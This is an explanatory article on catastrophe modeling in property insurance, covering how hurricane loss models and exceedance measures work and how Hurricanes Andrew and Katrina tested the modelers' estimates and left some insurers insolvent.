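# Catastrophe Modeling after Hurricane Andrew and the Pricing of Risks without Loss History

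## How catastrophe losses are priced and what a catastrophe model computes

Catastrophe modeling estimates how much rare disasters would cost insurers. A computer simulates thousands of possible hurricanes, earthquakes or floods, assigns each one a yearly probability, and calculates the damage it would do to a given set of buildings. Insurers use the results when they have too few past claims to average. The first commercial modeling firm, AIR Worldwide, opened in 1987, and its main rivals, RMS and EQECAT, followed in 1988 and 1994. Insurers were slow to adopt the models until Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992 and left at least 11 insurers insolvent, according to Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*. Verisk, a data company that bought AIR in 2002, now also sells models of terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks.

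### Premiums, reserves, capital and reinsurance

An insurer collects money now for claims it may have to pay later, and it has to decide on its premiums, reserves, capital and reinsurance. The premium, which is the price of a policy, has to cover the expected yearly loss, running costs, reinsurance and a profit margin. Reserves are money held to finish paying claims from events that have already happened. Capital is the insurer's own money, which absorbs losses in years worse than the premiums allowed for. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy against their own large losses. A typical contract pays the part of any single storm's cost between two amounts, say $5 billion and $20 billion.

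The expected loss matters most for the premium. For capital and reinsurance, the insurer needs to know how large its losses could be in a bad year, which is harder to estimate. *Report of the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party* (Fulcher, Archer-Lock and colleagues, 2006), a survey by British actuaries, gives the example of a company that caps its 1-in-100-year loss from a Tokyo earthquake at $50 million and requires its underwriters to stay within that limit.

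Insurers use the models differently when setting reserves, because they are estimating losses from a specific disaster already under way. About a day before a hurricane's landfall, modeling firms identify the simulated storms that most resemble it, and insurers look up the losses those storms would cause on their own policies. Fulcher and colleagues warn that companies relying on this method alone usually find that their final losses differ considerably from the estimate. Even a large catalog of simulated storms rarely contains a close match to the actual one.

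### Why past claims mislead

An insurer can estimate the expected loss from car accidents using its own claims records. If it insures 100,000 cars, each with a 5% chance of a claim in a year, it should expect 5,000 claims. If accidents happen independently, the count will be within about 140 of that figure in 19 years out of 20, so one year of claims is nearly enough to set the next year's price.

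An insurer might cover 100,000 houses on one stretch of coast. In most years no hurricane comes and few owners claim, but a single storm can damage tens of thousands of houses in an afternoon. Insurers use the term accumulation for many policies suffering losses from one cause at the same time. Insuring more houses on the same coast does not make the average loss more predictable, because they all share the same weather, so twenty years of claims from all 100,000 houses amount to only twenty observations.

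Fulcher and colleagues give the example of an earthquake fault that ruptures about once a century and an insurer that prices from ten years of past claims, a method actuaries call burning cost. If ruptures come at random, there is a 90% chance that none occurred in those ten years.

Before catastrophe models, the most common practice was to take the ratio of catastrophe losses to ordinary losses over many years and load future premiums by that ratio, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe Losses in Property/Casualty Insurance Ratemaking*. But old claims become a poor guide to future losses because, as Verisk points out, the number and value of properties change, along with building practices and repair costs. A hurricane that crossed an empty beach in the 1930s may have produced almost no claims, but the same storm could destroy a resort there today.

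Long records also contain little data on severe hurricanes and on individual regions. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) lists 75 hurricane landfalls in the state over 125 years. The Commission is the state panel that decides which hurricane models insurers may use to justify residential rates. Only three of the 75 storms were Category 5, the strongest class. Southwest Florida had six Category 4 landfalls and no Category 5. Northeast Florida had three hurricanes, none above Category 2. An insurer that priced strictly from this record would charge nothing for the risk of a Category 5 hurricane in the southwest, even though six Category 4 storms came ashore there.

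### The four modules

A catastrophe model makes up for missing loss history with a chain of calculations, each drawing on a field where data do exist. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the guide to an open-source modeling framework, calls this a bottom-up approach. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (2007), by Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood of RMS, divides the chain into four modules: a set of events, the strength of the hazard at each place, the resulting damage, and the terms of the insurance contracts.

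The event set is the model's catalog of simulated events, each with a yearly rate of occurrence. A hurricane in the catalog has a track, a central pressure, a forward speed and a radius of maximum wind, which is the distance from the center to the strongest winds. Modelers fit a probability distribution to each of these features in the historical record and then draw new combinations, so the catalog includes storms that nobody has seen. This gives a Category 5 landfall in southwest Florida a rate above zero. The Florida Commission requires every valid ZIP code in the state to have a positive expected loss.

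The data for a hurricane model come mostly from the official hurricane record, which has gaps. Lonfat and colleagues note that before 1950 the number and strength of storms across the Atlantic are uncertain, and that observers may have underrated some landfalls on thinly populated coasts, especially before 1900. Modelers can still check their rates for common storms against the record. Florida has had 26 recorded Category 1 landfalls, enough to show whether a model's rate is badly wrong. The Florida record also allows a rough test of whether hurricanes arrive independently. Of the 125 years, 74 had no Florida landfall, 31 had one and 20 had two or more. Independent arrivals at the same average rate would give about 69, 41 and 15. The difference is some sign of bunching but is not conclusive, so a modeler has to choose between the Poisson distribution, which assumes independence, and alternatives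 that allow for busy years.

For each simulated event, the hazard module then computes the intensity at every insured site, which is ground shaking for an earthquake and wind speed near the ground for a hurricane. A hurricane model starts from a pattern of winds around the storm's center, converts them to surface winds, slows them over rough ground such as forests and suburbs, and weakens the storm as it moves inland. These calculations use land-cover maps, the physics of moving air, and measurements from past storms.

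Any hurricane that passes over wind instruments can be used to test this module, even if it causes little damage. The Florida Commission has its reviewers compare modeled and observed winds for Charley (2004), Wilma (2005), Irma (2017) and Michael (2018), four storms with very different wind fields. Expected losses depend heavily on the details of the wind field. In a demonstration that varied six inputs at once, the Commission's reviewers found that for a Category 5 hurricane, knowing the radius of maximum wind would remove about 89% of the variance in expected losses, while knowing the central pressure would remove about 3%. For a Category 1 hurricane, the figures were 17% and 14%.

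The model next estimates damage using vulnerability functions, which are curves giving the expected share of value lost at each intensity of the hazard. Models contain many such curves because a wooden house from 1960 and a concrete apartment block suffer different damage in the same wind. Building descriptions can be very detailed. The test house in one of the Florida Commission's exercises, for example, is a single-story masonry building from 1995 with a gable roof, no shutters, and a half-inch plywood roof deck with nails every six inches along the edges. Engineers build the curves from insurers' claims, laboratory tests and surveys of damaged streets.

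Modelers can partly check the curve relating wind speed to damage at any time. A laboratory, for example, can load a roof until it fails. Reviewers can also test whether a model's results make sense, and the Florida Commission rejects a model in which expected losses rise when the building gets stronger. The curve is least reliable at the highest wind speeds because claims are plentiful for moderate winds but scarce for the most extreme ones, which occur in few storms and cover a small part of each.

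To apply the curves, the model needs data on the exposure, meaning the insured property with its value, location and characteristics. The insurer supplies these data, and they are often poor. Fulcher and colleagues found in 2006 that most American insurers could give street addresses, while insurers elsewhere usually passed on totals for whole zones. They also found that insured values commonly lagged behind inflation, so the model started with a value below the building's replacement cost. When a field is blank, the software fills in a default. An audit can find these errors before a disaster occurs.

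The last step, which modelers call the financial module, applies deductibles, limits and exclusions to the physical damage to calculate what the insurer pays. This calculation requires the spread of damage as well as the average. Suppose a storm does 3% damage on average to a group of $300,000 houses, each with a $6,000 deductible. If every house loses exactly 3%, or $9,000, the insurer pays $3,000 per house. If half the houses lose 6% and the other half lose nothing, the average damage is the same, but the insurer pays $12,000 on each damaged house, or $6,000 per house overall. Anyone with the contracts and a spreadsheet can check this arithmetic, though there may be disputes over what the wording covers.

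Modelers also run the whole model on past storms and compare the total loss with what insurers paid. The Florida Commission requires this for Irma, Michael and Ian (2022), among others. A matching total is limited evidence that the model is right, because winds that are too weak and damage curves that are too steep can offset each other in one storm but produce large errors in another. The Commission therefore bars modelers from adjusting one component to make up for a fault in another.

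None of these checks tests the rates of the largest events. Fulcher and colleagues observe that an actuary can find out within five or ten years whether the reserves were about right on average, but that no such test exists for a 1-in-100-year loss.

### The loss measures, with a worked example

Catastrophe model output comes in two common formats, which Homer and Li (2017) compare in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*. RMS supplied a list of events with a rate and an average loss for each. AIR supplied a list of simulated years and the losses in each, which resembles an ordinary claims history but can extend to 10,000 years. The same measures can be calculated from either format.

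The average annual loss (AAL) is the loss expected per year, averaged over all simulated years. If event *i* has yearly rate *r*ᵢ and causes loss *L*ᵢ, then

AAL = *r*₁*L*₁ + *r*₂*L*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*L*ₙ

The exceedance curve gives, for each size of loss *x*, the probability that a year brings a loss at least that large. It has two versions. The occurrence curve *O*(*x*) concerns the largest single event of the year, and the aggregate curve *A*(*x*) concerns the year's total:

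*O*(*x*) = P(largest event loss in the year ≥ *x*)

*A*(*x*) = P(sum of all event losses in the year ≥ *x*)

If events follow independent Poisson processes, the occurrence curve has a simple form. An event with rate *r* fails to occur in a given year with probability e^(−*r*). Write *R*(*x*) for the combined rate of all events that cost *x* or more. Then

*O*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*R*(*x*))

The aggregate curve has no such shortcut, so modelers usually estimate it from simulated years. They rank the years by total loss, largest first, and divide each year's rank by the number of years to get its exceedance probability. Verisk explains that in a catalog of 10,000 years, the 40th largest loss has an exceedance probability of 0.4%.

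The return period is one divided by the yearly exceedance probability, so a probability of 0.4% corresponds to a return period of 250 years. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of being reached in any year, regardless of what happened the year before, and a 26% chance of being reached at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

The probable maximum loss (PML) runs the curve backwards. It is the loss at a chosen return period *T*:

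PML(*T*) = the largest *x* for which *O*(*x*) ≥ 1/*T*

Despite the name, it is not a maximum. Homer and Li add that people use the term loosely, sometimes for the yearly total and sometimes for any large loss they have in mind.

The tail average, also called tail value at risk, is what Verisk defines as the expected loss beyond a given exceedance probability. In other words, it is the average loss over the worst fraction *p* of years:

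Tail average(*p*) = (1/*p*) × the integral of PML(1/*u*) for *u* from 0 to *p*

An event set with just four independent Poisson events is enough to see all of these at work.

| Loss if the event occurs | Yearly rate | Contribution to AAL | Chance of a single loss at least this large in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.10 | $0.10 billion | 12.2% | 8.2 years |
| $5 billion | 0.02 | $0.10 billion | 2.96% | 33.8 years |
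| $20 billion | 0.008 | $0.16 billion | 0.995% | 100.5 years |
| $60 billion | 0.002 | $0.12 billion | 0.200% | 500.5 years |

The average annual loss is $0.48 billion. Single losses of at least $20 billion have a combined rate of 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010 per year, so the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.010), or about 1%.

The two exceedance curves nearly coincide here because the chance of two or more events in a year is only 0.8%. They separate where smaller events can add up to a large annual loss. The chance of a single loss of $6 billion or more is 1.0%, since only the two largest events are that large. The chance that the year's total reaches $6 billion is 1.2%, because a $5 billion event and a $1 billion event in the same year would also reach it. The gap is much wider for a peril that strikes several times a season, and an insurer whose reinsurance covers only single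 large events would want to check the aggregate curve.

With so few events, the curve has large steps, and the probable maximum loss (PML) jumps from $5 billion at a return period of exactly 100 years to $20 billion at 101 years. Real event sets have tens of thousands of steps and produce smoother curves, but their PML still ignores the size of losses beyond the chosen return period. In the example, the 250-year PML would stay at $20 billion even if the largest event cost $120 billion instead of $60 billion. The tail average over the worst 0.4% of years would rise from about $40 billion to about $70 billion. However, this extra information is the least reliable part of the tail average, because it depends heavily on the events whose rates and losses are least certain.

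An insurer without a model might rely on 20 years of losses. The chance that neither of the two largest events occurred in that time is e^(−20 × 0.010), or 82%. Such a record would on average show losses of $0.20 billion a year, less than half the true figure of $0.48 billion. The other 18% of records would overstate the annual loss. A single $20 billion event would add $1 billion a year to the 20-year average, bringing it to about $1.2 billion, two and a half times the true figure. Although the method is unbiased when averaged over all possible histories, an insurer has to base its estimate on just one of them.

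A reinsurer is worse off because it is likely to have no past claims to price from. Suppose a contract pays the part of any single loss between $5 billion and $20 billion. Only the two largest events trigger it, and each costs the reinsurer $15 billion, so the expected cost is 0.010 × $15 billion, or $0.15 billion a year. There is an 82% chance that the reinsurer's 20-year record for this contract would contain no claims.

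Loss history is more misleading when rare events account for more of the expected loss. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article in a Casualty Actuarial Society journal, works through five hurricanes that cost a small insurer between $1 million and $15 million. The average annual loss is $278,000, and the fairly common Category 2 storm contributes the most to it. A 20-year record has a similar chance, 83%, of missing both of the strongest storms, but a record without them would still show about two thirds of the true average. In the four-event example, the two rarest events account for 58% of the expected loss, so a record without them understates the average by far more.

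### Chance variation and epistemic uncertainty

Even if the four rates and losses are exactly right, the insurer cannot know what next year's losses will be. The model describes this chance variation. With fixed losses, a formula in Homer and Li for the standard deviation of the annual loss reduces to the square root of the sum of each rate times the square of its loss. In the example, the standard deviation is $3.3 billion, about seven times the average annual loss. Insurers hold capital and buy reinsurance to deal with this kind of variation.

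The calculation also has sampling error because a simulation covers a limited number of years, but simulating more years reduces it. The Florida Commission wants the resulting standard error in each county's expected loss to be below 2.5%. Meeting that standard for the four-event example by plain simulation would take about 76,000 simulated years. A computer can easily simulate that many, far more than any insurer's claims records could cover.

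Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which model is right or whether a rate is 0.002 or 0.004, and simulating more years does not reduce it. For example, three Category 5 landfalls in 125 years give a best estimate of one every 42 years, but under a Poisson assumption the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200 years to one in 14. Running the event set for a million years at the one-in-42 rate can produce a smooth curve, but it does not narrow that interval.

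Experts disagree about which part of the hurricane record is relevant, which adds to the uncertainty from small samples. Lonfat and colleagues report an average of 1.2 hurricane landfalls a year in the United States from 1970 to 1994 and 2.2 a year over the following twelve years. Modelers had traditionally used the average since about 1900. Whether that average is appropriate depends on whether the busy years were a passing phase, a lasting change or luck, and modelers cannot tell which from the landfall counts alone. The Florida Commission asks modelers to give a 10% and a 90% bound beside each probable maximum loss, and many insurers average the results of rival models. Neither practice supplies the missing knowledge, but a range at least keeps readers from taking the single figure too literally.

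It takes a very long time to tell from losses which of two rival models is better. Two modelers might agree on everything in the example except the combined rate of the two largest events, which one puts at 1% a year and the other at 2%. Suppose twenty years pass without either event. The probability of this is 82% under the first model and 67% under the second, so someone who initially thought the two models equally likely to be right should now favor the lower rate by 55 to 45. In each of those years, the reinsurer had to quote a price for the contract covering losses between $5 billion and $20 billion without knowing whether its expected yearly cost was $0.15 billion or $0.30 billion.

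## Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the insurers it bankrupted

Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, Florida, some 20 miles south of downtown Miami, at about five in the morning on August 24, 1992. It cost insurers $15.5 billion, nearly four times as much as the previous record, set by Hurricane Hugo in South Carolina in 1989. Most insurers had believed that no hurricane on the American coast could cost the industry more than about $7 billion. Several small insurers failed within months, and the country's largest home insurer needed a rescue by its parent company.

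### How insurers judged hurricane risk before 1992

Insurers had once tracked the locations of the properties they covered. Churney and Ma (2012) of AIR describe how, from the 1930s, underwriters stuck pins in maps to avoid covering too many buildings on one stretch of coast. Most companies had stopped by the 1960s and 1970s because the work was slow and no very large loss had occurred to justify it.

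Before Andrew, reinsurers used an insurer's premiums as a proxy for its exposure. According to PropertyCasualty360, they asked insurers only for premiums by state and line of business. A company with $10 million of homeowners' premium in Florida might have spread its policies across the inland counties or sold them all within a mile of Miami Beach, and its reinsurer would have seen the same number. Premiums are also least accurate as a proxy where accuracy matters most, because an insurer that charges too little for coastal wind collects little premium there, which makes its coastal risk look small.

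*Hurricane Sidney* (Czapiewski, 1991), written a year before Andrew, shows how an imaginary London reinsurer could estimate its losses from an invented hurricane crossing Florida. The reinsurer sorts its contracts into those covering Florida, the whole United States and the world. For a nationwide client, it estimates the Florida share from the client's losses in past catastrophes or from published data by state. For contracts that reinsure other reinsurers, it uses price to judge which are likely to pay, assuming that the market charges less for cover that is less likely to do so. It might count every contract whose premium is at least 2% of the cover. It then assumes that some proportion of each group is lost, for a total of $7.5 million before its own reinsurance. Czapiewski, an actuary, calls the result a "guesstimate" and suggests asking the underwriters whether it looks reasonable.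 The method requires no wind speeds or list of buildings. It is partly circular, because reinsurers set those prices using their own sense of the risk.

Rate makers relied on about 30 years of losses to estimate how often storms would occur, an actuary at the Insurance Services Office told *Business Insurance* ("Computer models offer insurers more data on risk," 1997). By 1992 those 30 years included the 1970s and 1980s, when hurricanes were unusually scarce. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) contrasts that lull with the busy period from the late 1940s to the late 1960s. It also reports that insured property in Florida's coastal counties grew from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, so the same storm would have threatened 2.6 times as much insured property at the end of that period. Insurers who relied on recent claims therefore underestimated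 both the frequency of storms and the loss from each.

Insurers underestimated the worst possible hurricane loss even after Hugo, because they thought that storm had hit the city of Charleston directly. Hugo was a Category 4 hurricane and cost only about $4 billion, but its strongest winds came ashore well to the north, near the thinly populated town of McClellanville, as Karen Clark, AIR's founder, points out in PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Insurers still put the worst possible loss for the whole market at $7 billion, while others said $10 billion. Stipp reports in *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) that such figures encouraged most reinsurers to sell cover with no upper limit, since they expected to absorb a few billion dollars between them.

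### AIR and its rivals

Clark began as a researcher at the Boston office of Commercial Union, a British insurer that was worried about how much property it covered on the East Coast. Its managers would meet and agree on a probable maximum loss for each county. She later told StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, that the figures were "arbitrary." In 1986 she published a paper proposing computer simulation instead. When Commercial Union closed her research unit, she founded Applied Insurance Research, or AIR, in 1987. Her first client was a reinsurance broker, E.W. Blanch. AIR's two main rivals were RMS, which was in business before Andrew, and EQECAT, which opened after the storm had created a market.

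AIR had 30 to 35 clients by 1992, most of them London reinsurers, but few believed the largest losses its model produced. *In Nature's Casino* (Lewis 2007) describes a talk Clark gave at Lloyd's of London in the late 1980s. Her audience assumed that the worst catastrophe would cost a few billion dollars, while her model was producing single storms that cost more than $30 billion. She spoke for 45 minutes and nobody asked a question. Accounts of the model's highest results before Andrew vary. Clark has given figures of more than $30 billion and up to $60 billion, while Churney and Ma cite 1992 AIR documentation that shows Florida storms above $40 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is more than four times the accepted maximum.

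The underwriters had some reason to disbelieve Clark's model. It had never been tested against a severe hurricane in a large city, and the largest losses it projected were at least seven times the most insurers had ever paid for a storm. The underwriters had also made money for two decades with their own formulas, but this was poor evidence against Clark because most 20-year periods pass without a 1-in-100-year storm.

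### The estimate and the final bill

By nine o'clock on the morning of landfall, Clark had the storm's path and intensity. She ran them through the model and faxed her clients a loss figure of $13 billion. Accounts differ on whether she presented it as a central estimate, an upper figure or a number that losses might exceed. She told Insurance Journal in *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022) that one client bet her five pounds the total would stay under $6 billion. Lewis reports that another caller asked how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could cost.

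Most other early estimates were far lower. The American Insurance Services Group, an industry body, put the loss at $7.8 billion. Lloyd's had heard estimates of $4 billion to $8 billion for Florida, according to The Independent's *Any estimate is a guess*.

The industry body predicted the number of claims almost exactly but underestimated the average cost per claim by about half. It expected 685,000 claims in Florida costing $7.3 billion, or about $10,700 each. By the end of 1992, Florida's insurance department had recorded 680,000 claims costing $15.0 billion, or about $22,100 each. Prudential, too, underestimated its losses and had to quadruple its first estimate to more than $1 billion. It said that earlier hurricanes had generally destroyed at most 30% to 40% of the value of damaged properties, while Andrew was averaging 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prudential Boosts Andrew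 Damage Estimate* (1992).

### Which insurers failed

Insurers paid nearly all of the $15.5 billion in claims. Lecomte and Gahagan write that failed companies left more than $400 million unpaid, and guaranty funds later put the figure at $500 million, roughly 3% of the total. The failed companies were mostly very small. Eight of the nine insurers that Lecomte and Gahagan list as failing directly because of Andrew were based in Florida, and their combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) was less than $19 million.

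Nova Southern of Miami was typical. It had 9,300 policyholders and a surplus of just under $2 million, or about $210 per policy. The average homeowners' claim from Andrew in Florida was about $35,000, so the surplus would have covered 56 average claims, and reinsurance had to cover the rest. The company closed on December 7, 1992. Ocean Casualty had even less surplus per policy, about $120 for each of its 21,000 policies. Six of the nine companies were founded only in the mid-1980s, and most had lost part of their surplus in the year or two before the storm.

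State Farm had about a quarter of the Florida market and, according to The Independent, did not buy reinsurance. Stipp reports that the storm cost its home insurance subsidiary, State Farm Fire & Casualty, $4 billion and made it insolvent until the parent company put in emergency capital. A quarter of the $15.5 billion total insured loss is $3.9 billion, so State Farm's market share predicted its loss quite well. But the accepted maximum for the total, $7 billion, was far too low, and a quarter of that would have been $1.75 billion.

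Whether State Farm Fire & Casualty belongs in a list of failures is one reason the published counts disagree.

| Source | Failures counted |
|---|---|
| Lecomte and Gahagan | 9 directly caused by Andrew, plus 1 caused by the cost of the others |
| Churney and Ma | 11 |
| Stipp | 12 |
| Insurance Information Institute | At least 16 in 1992 and 1993 |

Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives both the institute's figure and an official count of at least 11. The institute's total covers two full years, so it may include companies that the storm weakened and that closed later. It may also include subsidiaries that survived on money from their parent companies. An earlier report by the institute's Florida representative listed eight insolvencies and, separately, an unstated number of such subsidiaries as "technical insolvencies." Insurance Journal doesn't name the companies in either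 count, so this is only the most likely explanation for the difference. Whichever count is used, unpaid claims were a small part of the loss.

### Who paid for the failures, and who took on the risk

Florida, like other states, had a guaranty fund that paid the claims of failed insurers by charging the surviving ones up to 2% of their premiums, or about $70 million a year. By early December 1992 the fund had paid $142 million and needed at least $300 million more, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida's Insurance Net Needs Help After Storm*. It was paying only hardship claims and living expenses, partly with money meant for other kinds of insurance. The legislature doubled the charge and authorized up to $500 million in bonds, which the city of Homestead issued in February 1993. By June the fund had paid about $430 million in claims. Insurers recovered the cost of the bonds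 through a surcharge on their customers, who therefore helped pay the claims of failed companies they had not chosen. The charges also bankrupted American Property and Casualty, which had a surplus of $2.1 million and could not afford its share.

In early 1993, Florida listed 39 surviving insurers that planned to drop a total of 844,433 policies. Lecomte and Gahagan give several reasons, including scarce reinsurance and new catastrophe model results, which indicated that the companies had more at risk than they had realized. The state responded by restricting cancellations, first for 90 days at a time and then for years. It also created an insurer of last resort, a forerunner of today's Citizens Property Insurance. By September 1996, this insurer had 937,000 residential policies and had taken on the concentrated risk that private companies wanted to shed. In early 1998, after private companies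 had taken over many of those policies, 83% of its remaining coverage was in Dade, Broward and Palm Beach counties, at the state's southeastern tip.

In November 1993, Florida set up a Hurricane Catastrophe Fund to reimburse insurers for part of their losses in a major storm. The fund charged each insurer according to the value, location and construction of its insured buildings, details that premium totals had not shown. By the end of 1997, the fund could pay about $8 billion, but it expected to borrow three quarters of that after a disaster and repay the debt by charging insurers.

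Private reinsurance became scarce, and prices rose by as much as 100%. Investors put $4 billion into eight new reinsurers in Bermuda, where taxes were low. Unlike Lloyd's, these companies had no old losses to pay off. One of them, Renaissance Re, opened with $141 million, received more than 500 requests for cover in its first two weeks and earned a 44% return in 1994. The new reinsurers capped what their contracts would pay and priced them with several catastrophe models. By 1997 they had about a quarter of the world market for catastrophe reinsurance, according to Stipp.

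Reinsurers' demand for data did much to make modeling standard. Immediately after Andrew, they began requiring insurers to report the value of the property they covered in each county, Clark said in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*. They later asked for these values by ZIP code and, from the 2000s, by exact location. An insurer that had compiled these figures to buy reinsurance could also run them through a model. One reinsurance actuary told Business Insurance in 1997 that many insurers ran the models to satisfy rating agencies and "just want something to show."

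### What Andrew tested

Andrew disproved the claimed $7 billion maximum, since a single larger loss is enough to refute an upper limit. It is less clear how much the storm confirmed about the models, though it is usually taken to have proved them right. Insurance Journal, for instance, describes Andrew as having "validated" the industry Clark had helped to create.

An event's expected yearly loss is its rate multiplied by its cost, and Clark estimated only the cost in her fax. By nine that morning, everyone knew that the storm had happened and where, so the calculation did not use the model's rates. Her estimate would have been $13 billion whether AIR's event set gave such storms a rate of one in 100 years or one in 25, but the expected yearly loss would have been $130 million at the first rate and $520 million at the second. A reinsurer that used the first rate when the second was correct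 could have charged a quarter of the right price.

Andrew's arrival is some evidence about the rate, and weighing it does not require a catastrophe model. The chance of at least one such storm in the six hurricane seasons AIR had been in business is 6% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one, which favors the higher rate by nearly four to one. But that ratio depends heavily on when the count begins. If Andrew was the only storm of its size in the 30 seasons up to 1992, the evidence favors the higher rate by only 1.6 to one.

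The fax was a better test of exposure and damage. AIR's figure was 16% too low, while the industry body's was 50% too low. But a close total can hide offsetting errors. Clark had warned that the loss would be higher if builders had ignored the building code, and investigators later found that many had. Shortages of materials and workers also raised the cost of repairs. The wind speeds were also in doubt. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, published that November, Clark (1992) insisted that Andrew was a Category 4 storm with winds much like Hugo's. The National Hurricane Center later raised it to Category 5. A presentation by Karen Clark & Company (2009) quotes one hurricane scientist who rejected the change and put the winds at 152 miles an hour, give or take 30. If the winds were stronger than AIR assumed, its total may have been close partly by luck.

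It is hard to rule out luck when judging AIR's estimate from one storm. On the day of landfall, the head of a British firm of loss assessors made a "best educated guess" of $15 billion, according to The Independent's *Hurricane may cost firms dollars 15bn*. He cited no model, but his figure was closer to the actual loss than AIR's. The better evidence for AIR is that its catalog already included Florida losses above $40 billion when most of the industry thought $7 billion was the limit.

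Better estimates of hurricane risk also probably would not have saved the companies that failed. Weak enforcement of the building code was partly to blame, but it cannot fully explain why losses were so much higher than expected. If damage across the industry had been in the 30% to 40% range that Prudential was used to, instead of 50%, the total would have been between $9 billion and $12 billion, still well above the supposed maximum. Even this comparison probably overstates the effect of weak enforcement, since stronger winds may have caused some of the extra damage.

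Insurers' lack of capital and reinsurance explains more of the failures than their lack of catastrophe models. A Lloyd's official told The Independent that reinsurance had become so expensive by 1992 that American insurers were keeping more of the risk themselves. Nova Southern had $210 behind each policy in a place where one storm could reach thousands of them, which it could have worked out with a map and a calculator. Insurers have also continued to fail since modeling was adopted. The R Street Institute's *Florida's Failing Insurers* (2022) counts seven Florida insurers that became insolvent between 2017 and April 2022, and attributes the failures more to litigation than to the weather.

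Clark wrote in her 1992 article that Andrew was "not a rare event" and that insurers should expect multi-billion-dollar hurricane losses every few years on average. The evidence for this was the long hurricane record and the growth of the coast, and it was just as strong before the storm. Modelers still disagreed about hurricane rates in 1997. That year, RMS said that existing models had greatly overstated the chance of hurricanes in parts of the Northeast and understated it around Houston. EQE made similar changes to its model. AIR said it had needed no major revision, and RMS's competitors suspected that RMS was merely correcting its own mistakes.

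A modeler at Renaissance Re told Business Insurance that year that "no one knows if the numbers are right or wrong" in absolute terms. He valued the models for distinguishing good portfolios from bad ones, which they could do even if every hurricane rate were double the true rate. But the errors RMS described varied by region, so a reinsurer using the old rates to compare a portfolio in Houston with one in Boston could have chosen the worse one.

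## Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and what the models left out

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on August 29, 2005, and flooding covered up to 80% of New Orleans. Private insurers paid more than $41 billion, the most a natural disaster had ever cost them. Insurers had widely adopted catastrophe models in the decade after Andrew, and Muir-Wood and Grossi (2008), who both worked for RMS, call Katrina a "potent test" of the method in *The catastrophe modeling response to Hurricane Katrina*. On the day of landfall, RMS, AIR and EQECAT all published loss estimates as ranges, with midpoints less than half the eventual total.

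### The estimates and the final total

| Date in 2005 | EQECAT | RMS | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 28 (day before landfall) | $15 billion to over $30 billion | Possibly over $9 billion in New Orleans alone | Loss scenarios for clients |
| August 29 (landfall) | $9–16 billion | $10–25 billion | $12–26 billion |
| August 30 | | | $18–25 billion |
| September 2 | | $20–35 billion | |
| By September 9 | $14–22 billion | $40–60 billion | |
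| September 28 | | | $26.1 billion |

EQECAT cut its range of loss estimates almost in half on the afternoon of landfall because Katrina had weakened from Category 5 (Ruquet, 2005, *Amount of damage caused by flooding hampers estimate of industry's ultimate exposure*). Weaker winds do less damage to roofs, but the storm had already built up a high storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane's winds drive onshore.

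AIR's range at landfall reflected uncertainty about the storm. A day later, with the track known, AIR Worldwide (2005) narrowed the range to $18–25 billion. That same afternoon, AIR reported in a bulletin that a levee had broken and that as much as 80% of New Orleans was under water. The flooding was a large new source of loss, and the final total fell far outside the narrowed range.

RMS treated the storm and the New Orleans flood as separate losses, and its September 2 estimate left out the flood. On September 9 it raised the estimate to $40–60 billion, including $15–25 billion for the flood, as Claims Journal (2005) reported. Rival firms' estimates that day still ranged from $14 billion to $25 billion.

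Property Claim Services (PCS), which compiles industry totals, belonged to AIR's parent company, ISO. PCS first put the loss at $34.4 billion in October 2005 and had raised it to $38.1 billion by May 2006. Its final count, in August 2007, was more than $41 billion, a figure cited by Lorsolo and Ramanathan (2015) of AIR. PCS leaves out oil platforms, ships and liability claims. In *Hurricane Katrina*, a presentation for the consultants Towers Perrin, Collins (2005) put marine and energy losses at $4–6 billion and liability at $1–3 billion. Adding these to the PCS count gives roughly $46–50 billion, which is within RMS's range. AIR's final estimate covered only property on land and was 36% below the PCS total.

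*Through the Eye of the Storm*, a retrospective by AIR's present owner, Verisk, puts AIR's flood work within 5% of PCS's eventual figures. The $26.1 billion estimate is within 5% only of PCS's first total, and only with 30% added for inflated repair costs.

### What insurers' own models had shown beforehand

An industry estimate made after landfall, like AIR's fax during Andrew, starts from a known storm and uses the modeling firm's own database of property. Before the season, insurers had instead run their own policies through the models' whole event set to decide how much to insure on each coast and how much reinsurance to buy. Their complaints were mainly about these results. A vice chairman of Chubb, which lost $511 million, said that its losses and the industry's had "significantly exceeded" what existing models suggested, according to Canadian Underwriter (2005).

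AIR replied that its model had already included losses as large as Katrina's. Lalonde (2006), in *Why Don't Catastrophe Models Work*, showed that Katrina's loss fell well within the firm's pre-2005 exceedance curve for the industry. Both sides could be right, because a nationwide curve can include $40 billion losses from Florida storms alone. Collins estimated that a repeat of the 1926 Miami hurricane would have cost insurers $65.3 billion in 2005, compared with $14.5 billion for a repeat of Hurricane Betsy, which hit Louisiana in 1965.

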